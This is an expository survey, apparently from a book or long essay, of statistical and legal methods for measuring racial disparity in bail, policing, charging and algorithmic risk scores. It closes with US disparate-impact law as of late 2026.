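In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) doubt that we can coherently ask how an algorithm would have treated someone of a different race. They imagine Nora, a Latina applicant who is denied admission, and consider what it could mean for her not to be Latina. People who think races don't exist can't imagine changing someone's race. Constructivists think race exists because of social hierarchy, and on this view, they argue, we arguably can't vary race separately from the fight against injustice. They reject the remaining view, that race is a set of biological traits, as scientifically outdated. Like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, they don't think asking about perceived race instead avoids the problem.

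Whether one person would have been treated differently depends on which imagined world we compare with ours. On one standard account, we look at the worlds most similar to ours in which the supposed change happens. This account has trouble with the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. The claim seems true, but a world in which he pressed the button and it failed would be much more like ours. It is also unclear which worlds are most similar when the supposed change is to a person's race. Anthis and Veitch discuss Bob, a Black defendant, and ask whether a white Bob would also have white parents or grandparents, and whether his family would still live in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

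A defender can reject the claim that only a biological view of race is left. Constructivists believe that history could have gone differently, so they can ask how Nora would have fared if other people had treated her as white from birth, without taking any view about biology. Kusner and colleagues also regard a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that do not rely on imagined interventions, and uses the law school data to show that these criteria can have different implications for the same models than criteria that do.

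The problem of similarity is more serious, but analysts can reduce it by saying exactly what changes and what stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state what they take race to be and to justify their choice of comparison. For the Black arrestee with a record, we could ask what would have happened if police had patrolled every neighbourhood equally and nothing else had been different. Equal patrols would presumably remove some records and add none, so a third of Black arrestees with a record would not have one. This arrestee's chance of a charge would fall from 65% to 55%. That estimate is much easier to defend than the 20-point difference for a whole life as a white person, but it covers only the part of the disadvantage that comes from patrols.

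## Comparing people who would have had the same outcome

An analyst can compare Black and white defendants who would all avoid rearrest if a judge released them, whatever their criminal records. This requires imagining a different decision rather than a different race, so the analyst doesn't have to work out what a Black defendant's life would have been like as a white person. The analyst still has to work out whether defendants whom judges detained would have been rearrested if released.

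### Outcomes missing from the records

A court's records don't show whether the defendants it detained would have been arrested again if released. If judges tend to detain the people they consider most dangerous, the rearrest rate among released defendants is a poor guide to the rate detained defendants would have had.

In other settings, the records contain an outcome for everyone, but the decision may have changed it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Every student with a tutor passes, but the tutoring sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

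Suppose 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail an exam without help, and 10 of those boys get a tutor and pass. The model flags all 40 students. Ninety boys pass, including the 10 whom the model flagged, so the false positive rate is 11% for boys and zero for girls. An auditor who used these results would conclude that the model is unfair to boys, although it made no mistakes about who needed a tutor.

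### Counterfactual error rates

Coston and colleagues replace the recorded outcome with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have under a baseline decision, which is usually to do nothing. For bail, the baseline is release, and Y⁰ equals 1 if the defendant would have a new arrest after release. The familiar criteria for risk scores then become:

- Counterfactual calibration: among people in each group with scores near 40%, about 40% have Y⁰ = 1.
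- Counterfactual predictive parity: among people with the same prediction, Y⁰ = 1 is equally common in each group.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: among people with the same Y⁰, the chance of a flag is the same in each group.

The third criterion is the counterfactual version of equal error rates. The false positive rate, for example, becomes the share flagged among people who would have avoided rearrest if released, including those whom judges detained. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, note that calibration and equal error rates conflict for Y⁰ just as they do for recorded outcomes.

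Coston and colleagues make three assumptions to estimate these quantities from ordinary records. The decision about one person must not affect another person's outcome, and every kind of person in the data must have some chance of receiving the baseline decision. Among people who are alike on the recorded factors, the decision must also be unrelated to Y⁰, which rules out judges acting on relevant facts missing from the records.

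If the assumptions hold, released defendants can stand in for similar defendants whom judges detained. When 40% of released defendants with a certain kind of file are arrested again, a detained defendant with the same kind of file counts as 0.4 of a person who would have been arrested again if released and 0.6 of a person who would not. Coston and colleagues correct these predictions using the actual outcomes of released defendants, giving the most weight to released defendants of a kind that judges usually detain.

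Mishler and colleagues simulate another school to show what can go wrong without this step. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The school already tutors 60% of the minority students who need it and 40% of the majority students who do. A model has equal error rates on the exam results, flagging 80% of students who fail and 10% of students who pass in both groups.

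If tutoring always works, the students who needed a tutor and got one are among those who pass, so the model flags only 10% of them. Overall, it flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%) and 52% of the majority students who need one. If the school then gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students who get the tutor they need would fall from 60% to 38%.

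Coston and colleagues found a similar problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and an investigation can reduce the risk to a child. A model trained on recorded outcomes therefore underestimated the risk in cases that staff had investigated. If staff had used it to choose which half of the calls to investigate, they would have missed nearly 50% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. With a model trained to predict what would happen without an investigation, they would have missed 27%.

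The second model was well calibrated for both racial groups when evaluated against estimates of Y⁰. It seemed poorly calibrated by race when evaluated against recorded outcomes, because staff investigated Black families more often and the investigations reduced their risk.

### Flipping scores to equalise the errors

Mishler and colleagues adjust existing yes-or-no predictions to bring them close to counterfactual equalized odds. They change some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend only on a person's race and original prediction. They choose the four probabilities that produce the fewest errors while keeping the racial gaps in both error rates below a set limit.

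They tried it on the COMPAS data from Broward County, with a limit of 5 percentage points.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before | 43% | 24% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, after | 39% | 42% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before | 30% | 53% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, after | 36% | 41% |

The method removed the flag from 9% of flagged Black defendants and added one to 23% of unflagged white defendants. The share of wrong predictions rose from 36% to 39%.

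Most of the reduction in the false positive gap came from wrongly flagging more white defendants. That satisfies the definition, but a white defendant who was flagged at random would have good reason to object. Flagging everyone or no one would also satisfy the definition. On the child-welfare data, the method came very close to flagging no one when Mishler and colleagues weighted false positives more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives.

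They present the COMPAS results as an illustration and avoid strong conclusions about the tool. The data don't record whom judges released, so they treated anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. They also couldn't tell whether age, sex, prior crimes and the degree of the charge were enough to make released and detained defendants comparable.

Mishler and colleagues think fairness in scores should matter less than fairness in the decisions people make with them, because judges can override a score.

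### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply their definition to the decisions. They also argue that Y⁰ leaves out half of what matters, because two people who would both commit a crime if released may behave differently if detained. Principal fairness requires that people whom the decision would affect in the same way have the same chance of each decision, whatever their race. In symbols,

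Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R),

where D is the decision, A is race, and R is the pair of outcomes a person would have if detained and if released.

With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, there are four kinds of defendant. Imai and Jiang give an example with 500 people in each of two groups.

| When the defendant would commit a new crime | Group A | Group B | Share detained, both groups |
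|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Never | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness because the detention rates in each row are the same for both groups. But the decisions fail counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released (the first two rows), the judge detains 66% of group A and 62% of group B. The rate is higher for group A because it has more people who would commit a crime either way, and the judge detains those people most often.

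If nobody could commit a crime in detention, the first and third rows would be empty and the two definitions would agree. Imai and Jiang say this assumption doesn't hold for real detention, citing a field experiment with a pretrial risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains how to use such an experiment to test whether a score makes judges fairer. Researchers measure the largest gap between groups within each kind of defendant, then compare the gaps with and without the score. The choice of definition matters more for decisions such as lending, where a loan may help some borrowers and harm others.

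Principal fairness is harder to check than counterfactual equalized odds, because nobody observes both of a person's outcomes. Imai and Jiang assume that the recorded factors include everything used to make the decision. They also assume that detention never causes a crime, which leaves three kinds of defendant. Suppose 10% of a group would commit a crime if detained and 40% would if released. Then 10% would commit one either way, 30% only if released, and 60% in neither case. The second assumption is fairly plausible for crimes before trial. It would be less plausible over several years, since detention can make people lose their jobs.

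A judge can satisfy principal fairness and still treat people differently because of their race. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, the decision depends on a factor that is unrelated to crime but tends to be higher in one group. A single cutoff selects 84% of that group and 36% of the other, which violates principal fairness. Setting a stricter cutoff for the first group lowers its rate to 36% as well, which satisfies principal fairness. The single cutoff satisfies counterfactual fairness, but the separate cutoffs violate it.

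### A bail example

Suppose judges make bail decisions about 100 Black and 100 white defendants. Of these, 30 Black defendants and 20 white defendants would be arrested again if released.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Would avoid rearrest | 70 | 80 |
| Share of these released | 80% | 90% |
| Would have a new arrest | 30 | 20 |
| Share of these released | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all defendants released | 71% | 82% |

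The raw gap is 11 points. The gap is 10 points among people who would avoid rearrest and zero among people who would be rearrested. We can combine these two gaps into one number by weighting them by each category's share of all 200 defendants, 75% and 25% respectively. The disparity at equal potential outcomes is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 points.

The other 3.5 points arise because the share of defendants who would have a new arrest is 10 points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants, and judges release these defendants less often. Compared with defendants of the same race who would not have a new arrest, their release rate is 30 points lower if they are Black and 40 points lower if they are white, an average of 35 points. Multiplying this average by the 10-point difference in risk gives 3.5 points.

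The judges could produce this table without considering race. Suppose everyone who would have a new arrest has a prior record. Among defendants who would avoid a new arrest, 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have one. The judges detain a random half of the people with a record and release everyone else. The direct effect of race is zero, but the disparity at equal potential outcomes is still 7.5 points, because among defendants who would avoid a new arrest, Black defendants are twice as likely as white defendants to have a record.

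A judge could reasonably object that nobody knows in advance which defendants would be arrested again. In this example, about 52% of Black defendants with a record and 56% of white defendants with one would be, so a record helps predict a new arrest in both groups. The 7.5 points measure how the judges' rule affects people who would have behaved in the same way, but not whether the judges could have found a better rule.

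The court's own records would contain only part of the table. They would show new arrests for 15 of the 71 released Black defendants (21%) and 10 of the 82 released white defendants (12%). If an analyst assumed that detained defendants were no riskier than released defendants of the same race, the estimated disparity would be 11 points, the same as the raw gap.

The analyst needs only one more number for each group, the share who would have a new arrest if judges released everyone. If that share is 30% for Black defendants, then 30 of the 100 would have a new arrest and 70 would not. Judges released 15 of those 30 and 56 of those 70, so the release rates are 50% and 80%.

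### The New York bail study

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the missing numbers for New York City. The city's courts rotate judges through shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how often the whole group has a new arrest or misses a court date.

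No judge releases everyone, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient judges. In the bail example, one judge releases 71% of Black defendants, and 21% of those released are arrested again. Suppose a more lenient judge releases 90%, and 27% of those released are arrested again. A straight line through these two points gives an estimated re-arrest rate of about 30% if all Black defendants were released.

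The study covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases in the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have been arrested again or missed a court date if judges had released everyone.

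With those rates, the racial gap among defendants with the same potential outcome was 4.2 points, or 62% of the original 6.8. Two other ways of extrapolating gave 5.4 points, or 79%. By the more cautious estimate, closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants each year.

Unlike the methods of Coston and colleagues and of Imai and Jiang, this method still works if judges use information that the files don't include, because it relies on the near-random assignment of judges instead of on comparing similar files. But it assumes that judges affect later misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and that the extrapolation is accurate.

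The extrapolation would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole disparity. If the white rate is right, the Black rate would have to be 51.6% instead of the estimated 43.6%. The adjustment for differences between courts and periods is a weaker part of the analysis. When Arnold and colleagues let these differences vary more flexibly from judge to judge, the estimates were similar but too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

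Adjusting for criminal history and the type of charge reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5. This adjustment is a mistake for the paper's purposes, because a judge who puts too much weight on criminal history may disadvantage Black defendants by doing so.

### The same test for an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal history. They left out race and set the cutoff so that the model recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

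To measure the disparity, they also needed to estimate, for each group, the share of people whom the model would release and who would then be arrested again or miss a court date. They did this by extrapolating from lenient judges in the same way.

| | Raw gap in release | Gap at equal potential outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Algorithm without race | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |

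So although the algorithm never used race, its disparity was nearly twice the judges'. A simpler model, similar to a widely used pretrial tool, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

The missing outcomes made a fairly small difference in New York. An audit that used only released defendants would have understated the algorithm's disparity by 1.2 points. The error could be larger where judges release fewer people or choose them differently.

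*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) eliminates the disparity by measuring how the algorithm's inputs differ between people of different races who have the same potential outcome, and removing those differences. The new algorithms also predicted more accurately because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

### When the outcome itself is biased

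All of these comparisons depend on choosing the right outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care tended to cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

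As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. In this simulation, the Black share of patients who received extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

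An auditor who compared patients with equal costs could have missed this problem, and more accurate cost data would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they also had data on illness, which let them compare equally ill patients.

Rearrest is a harder case because nobody has a complete record of the crimes police miss. Suppose that, of the 30 Black defendants in the bail example who would be rearrested, 10 would be rearrested only because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Under equal policing, 20 defendants in each group would be rearrested and 80 would not.

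If judges release half of those 10 defendants, they release 61 (56 + 5) of the 80 Black defendants who would avoid rearrest under equal policing, or 76%, compared with 72 of the 80 white defendants, or 90%. The overall disparity is now 11 points instead of 7.5. The additional 3.5 points come from a difference in policing that had looked like a difference in risk.

Arnold and colleagues accept that their estimate has this problem. If police are more likely to arrest a Black defendant than a white one who commits the same crime, the study overstates Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants' and so understates the disparity. They repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, and found a similar disparity. This may be the best evidence in the study, since New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court.

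Missed court dates can still reflect earlier disadvantages. Someone may miss a hearing because an employer won't give them the morning off, and discrimination may have limited their choice of jobs. Arnold and colleagues deliberately leave such causes out of their measure, so a disparity of zero would mean only that judges did not add to those disadvantages.

Imai and Jiang describe a person's potential outcomes as characteristics fixed before the decision. That is reasonable if the outcome is a crime, but less so if it is an arrest, because a defendant could go from "would have a new arrest" to "would avoid one" by moving to a street with fewer patrols.

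## Separating justified from unjustified differences, and what the law asks

An analyst can also measure disparity as the gap that remains between groups that are alike on the allowable factors (those that justify a difference in treatment). This doesn't require imagining that anyone's race, or any decision, had been different, or making any claim about what race causes. However, someone has to defend the choice of factors.

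### Allowable factors in health care

In its 2002 report *Unequal Treatment*, the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity in health care as a racial or ethnic difference in quality that is not due to access to care, patients' clinical needs, their preferences, or how appropriate a treatment is for them. When Thomas McGuire and colleagues turned this definition into a statistical method, they adjusted for health but counted differences due to income and education as part of the disparity. Their method gives minority patients the same distribution of health as white patients and leaves their incomes unchanged.

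John Jackson later put this in more general terms: the analyst equalises the allowable factors alone. If a stands for the allowable factors, the disparity is

Σₐ [E(Y | b, a) − E(Y | w, a)] × Pr*(a),

where Pr*(a) is a single mix of allowable factors that the analyst applies to both groups. Everything else keeps its usual pattern within each group.

Suppose a clinic treats every ill patient who has insurance and turns away the rest. If 90% of ill white patients and 70% of ill Black patients have insurance, the disparity is 20 percentage points when illness is the only allowable factor. An analyst who also adjusted for insurance would find no disparity.

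*Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) makes this kind of comparison between the heart health of Black women and white men of the same age and genetic vulnerability. It notes that the difference is not causal without further assumptions, such as that no confounders were omitted.

### The charging office without an effect of race

In the charging example, the answer depends on how much of the prior record is allowable.

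| Allowable factors | Disparity |
|---|---|
| The whole prior record | 5 points |
| The record a person would have under equal policing | 11 points |
| None | 14 points |

(The 11 points use the Black arrestees' mix of allowable factors.)

Path-specific effects gave the same three numbers, but the numbers mean something different here. If the hidden witness statements explain the whole 5-point gap at equal records, 5 points is still the correct gap between arrestees with equal records, although it is the wrong answer to the causal question.

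The 5-point gap is a disparity only if the statements don't belong on the list, perhaps because police search harder for witnesses when the suspect is Black. If they do belong, the disparity is zero, and the analyst needs to see the statements to establish that.

The analyst also doesn't need to decide how records came to differ by race. One analyst may think race affected the records and another may attribute the difference to a shared history, but both get 14 points if nothing is allowable. By contrast, every effect in Leavitt's family is causal, including the one that lets records vary with race.

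The 11-point figure is an exception. The files don't show who would have had a record under equal policing, so calculating the figure requires a causal claim, though one about patrols rather than race.

### How much of the gap a change would close

A descriptive gap doesn't tell the office how to shrink it. The sociologist Ian Lundberg proposed the gap-closing estimand for this purpose:

E[Y(t) | Black] − E[Y(t) | white].

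Here Y(t) is the outcome a person would have if everyone received treatment t. Race only determines which group a person is in, and the hypothetical change is to the treatment, which an office or a legislature could alter.

Suppose the charging office seals all prior records, and prosecutors then treat everyone as they now treat people without a record. They would charge 35% of Black arrestees and 30% of white arrestees, leaving a gap of 5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that prosecutors respond to the record itself. If people with records face charges more often partly because police in their districts supply more witnesses, sealing the records would close less of the gap.

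The result also depends on who receives the treatment. *Nonparametric estimation of the interventional disparity indirect effect among the exposed* (2023) notes that policymakers often have to choose between helping only a high-risk group and intervening more broadly. If the office sealed only Black arrestees' records, prosecutors would charge 35% of Black arrestees and 39% of white arrestees, which would reverse the gap.

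A less drastic intervention makes a factor as common in one group as in the other, as in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017). If records were as common among Black arrestees as among white arrestees, prosecutors would charge 44% of Black arrestees, again leaving a 5-point gap. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) applies this idea to pay in western Germany and finds that a substantial part of the gap between men and women would close if women had the same distribution of work experience as men.

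Justice doesn't necessarily require a policy that would close a gap. Sealing records would also hide offences that equal policing would have recorded, and many people think prosecutors should know about those.

### When a control hides the disparity

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for certain promotions. Far fewer Black than white employees had one, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with equal education could have found no racial gap in promotions, because that comparison would have removed the effect of the diploma requirement.

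The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias. It is the opposite of omitted-variable bias, which arises when the analyst leaves out a factor that does justify a difference. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that deals with both.

*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the paper, models *Griggs* in its supplement using three facts about each employee: race, experience and whether the employee has a diploma. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from zero to 100%. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and both groups have the same mix of experience. The company then promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. The gap averages 20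 points between white and Black employees with equal experience, but it is zero between those who also have the same education.

The model does not assume that race caused anyone to lack a diploma. Traag and Waltman's causal definition of disparity requires that link. They describe *Griggs* as a diploma bias that produces a racial disparity, because race affected who could get a diploma.

Few factors are as irrelevant as the diploma in this model. Most tell a decision-maker at least a little, so sorting them into allowable and non-allowable would either hide some disparity or ignore some justification. Jung and colleagues instead let each factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to achieve or prevent. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

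1. Estimate each person's risk from everything recorded before the decision. For a police frisk, the risk is the chance that the person has a weapon.
2. Compare how often officials take the action against people of different races who have equal risk.
3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

The estimand is

∫ [logit Pr(D = 1 | b, μ) − logit Pr(D = 1 | w, μ)] f(μ) dμ,

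where D is the decision, μ is the risk, f(μ) is the distribution of risk in the population, and logit means the logarithm of the odds. In practice, the analyst fits a regression with only race and estimated risk as inputs.

### What New York officers' frisks show

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

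| What the analyst adjusts for | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than the raw disparity because stopped white people were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black people and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic people). Adjusting for everything made the disparity smaller because officers recorded facts such as "furtive movements", which vary with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon.

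Perhaps the police had a good reason to frisk low-risk people more often in some places, for example to deter crime. After the researchers also adjusted for the precinct and the type of location, the odds ratio stayed at about 2.0 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people. An unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon would not have explained the disparity either. (The revised paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, replaces this check with one based on the average error in the risk estimates.)

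How the analyst averages over risk can change the size of a risk-adjusted disparity, and sometimes its direction. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk. Officers frisked white people least at every level of risk, so the direction of their disparity with either group doesn't depend on the averaging.

Frisks suit the method well because their purpose, finding weapons, is fairly clear. For charging decisions, people could disagree about whether the aim is to win convictions or to prevent crime, and a prior record might predict one better than the other. A dispute about which factors are allowable would then become a dispute about the purpose of charging.

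### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas combine the two kinds of comparison. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people of different races. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between people whose files are identical apart from race. The remainder is systemic discrimination, which arises because equally qualified people of different races have different files.

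For the charging office, suppose that two arrestees are equally "qualified" if both, or neither, would have a record under equal policing.

| | Would have no record | Would have a record | Average over Black arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Systemic | 10 points | 0 points | 6 points |
| Total | 15 points | 5 points | 11 points |

The systemic 10 points in the first column come from the Black arrestees who have a record only because of heavier policing.

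A simulation by Jung and colleagues produces a disparity with no direct part. They used the New York data to generate 10 million artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race once the other recorded facts were known. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. An ordinary regression on 100,000 of these stops found similar frisk rates for all three groups. This result is correct for direct discrimination but leaves out the systemic part of the disparity.

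The split depends on how the analyst defines qualification. If the analyst defines it by the actual record, the charging office has no systemic discrimination, and the total no longer includes the 6 points from heavier policing.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Legal scholars distinguish anti-classification, the principle that decision-makers should not sort people by race, from anti-subordination, the principle that they should not entrench a group's disadvantage. Xiang (2022) discusses this contrast in the context of algorithmic bias. Each principle roughly corresponds to a doctrine in US law.

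Courts often use a but-for test to decide whether disparate treatment, or treating someone differently because of race, has occurred. The Supreme Court described this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The direct effect of perceived race, such as the second-stage effect that Gaebler and colleagues estimate, is the average result of this test over many decisions.

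The direct effect does not match the law exactly. A plaintiff needs to show what happened in a particular case, and an average effect of 5 points doesn't identify which charges would have been different. Disparate treatment also depends on intent. According to Jung and colleagues, a constitutional claim usually needs evidence beyond a statistical gap, such as an admission of an improper motive.

Too many controls can hide intentional discrimination as well. Lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, even if a lender had refused certain neighbourhoods because of their residents' race.

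Disparate impact concerns the effects of a policy, whatever its motive. The Constitution does not prohibit it in general, so a claim has to rest on a statute or regulation. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, describe the usual legal test:

- Adverse impact: the plaintiff shows that the policy falls more heavily on a minority group.
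- Justification: the defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate goal. In employment cases this defence is known as business necessity.
- Less discriminatory alternative: if the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a workable alternative would serve the goal as well with less adverse impact.

For example, requiring software engineers to have a computer science degree excludes a larger share of Black applicants, but the degree teaches skills the job needs. Duke Power could not defend its diploma requirement this way.

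Each legal question has a statistical counterpart. The charging office illustrates the match, although disparate-impact law mostly covers employment, housing and credit.

| Legal question | Closest quantity | Charging office |
|---|---|---|
| Did race change the decision? | Direct effect | 5 points |
| Does the policy fall more heavily on one group? | Raw gap | 14 points |
| Does a legitimate goal justify the difference? | Gap at equal allowable factors | 5 or 11 points |
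| Would an alternative do less harm? | Gap under the alternative | 9 points if decisions ignored race |

Auditors of algorithms often use a simpler test, the four-fifths rule from employment law. A practice fails if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give an example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, a ratio of 74%. They argue that the ratio is not a legal rule for deciding whether discrimination occurred. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 90% of Black applicants and 95% of white applicants, the ratio is about 95%, which passes the test, but Black applicants are twice as likely to be rejected.

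### Where statistical measures and the law part ways

Grossman and colleagues argue that the gap at equal potential outcomes, which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used to study bail, does not measure disparate impact. They imagine a judge who knows whether each defendant has a 10% or a 40% risk of breaking the terms of release. The judge releases all the low-risk defendants and detains all the high-risk ones. One group has 30 high-risk defendants out of 100, and the other has 40 out of 100.

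Among defendants who would obey the terms, the judge releases 63 of 81 in the first group (78%) and 54 of 78 in the second (69%). The overall disparity at equal outcomes is about 9 points, although the judge treats people with equal risk identically. To reduce it, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because error rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group as well as on the judge's rule.

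The earlier bail example shows the same disagreement. The disparity was 7.5 points when comparing people with equal outcomes, but it would be close to zero when comparing people with equal risk, because the judges detained half of the people with a record in each group.

Grossman and colleagues are right that a gap at equal outcomes cannot prove a policy illegal. The gap can still be worth measuring, because it is total discrimination in Bohren and colleagues' sense if we define qualification as what a person would actually do after release. Comparing people at equal risk also has a limitation, because the quality of the analyst's risk estimates depends on the recorded facts. If better information would have shown that many of the detained defendants were safe to release, a test based on the recorded facts would miss this. A plaintiff could raise the problem at the third step by proposing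 a better rule.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, like Hardt and colleagues, treats unequal error rates as a warning sign rather than proof, and most of this criticism doesn't seem to undermine that view. Grossman and colleagues reply that selection rates already serve as a warning sign in court and are easier for non-statisticians to interpret.

They then applied the legal steps to about 1.5 million stops by California police in 2022. When officers had discretion, they searched 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. Most of the ten largest agencies also searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband.

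In the last step, the researchers looked for better search rules and built one that an officer could apply by adding two small whole numbers and comparing the total with a cutoff. In most of the ten agencies, such a rule would be expected to find at least as much contraband with no more searches and a smaller racial gap.

These results assume that officers search only to find contraband and that the records include everything relevant they saw. Grossman and colleagues call the results suggestive and note that it is unclear whether disparate-impact law applies to the police. The choice of measure mattered less here than in the bail example. Arnold and colleagues' method gave broadly similar results, probably because the racial groups had similar levels of risk in most places.

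Disparate-impact law can also permit harm that everyone shares. Suppose police search 1% of Black residents and 1% of white residents each year, partly because of a useless criterion. Dropping the criterion would cut the rates to 0.5% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents. Both groups would be better off, but the law would not require the change because it would create a racial gap.

### US law at the end of 2026

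President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). According to the order, the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give this kind of enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and consent judgments. It also instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

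The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. The Department of Education followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI disparate-impact regulations, so when an agency repeals them, nobody else can enforce them.

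The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases on 7 August 2026 (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies consider race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, but the report of this does not describe a final decision (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

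But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and courts have also recognised it under housing and credit laws, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains. The Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015. So workers and tenants can still sue over a screening algorithm, even if no federal agency does.

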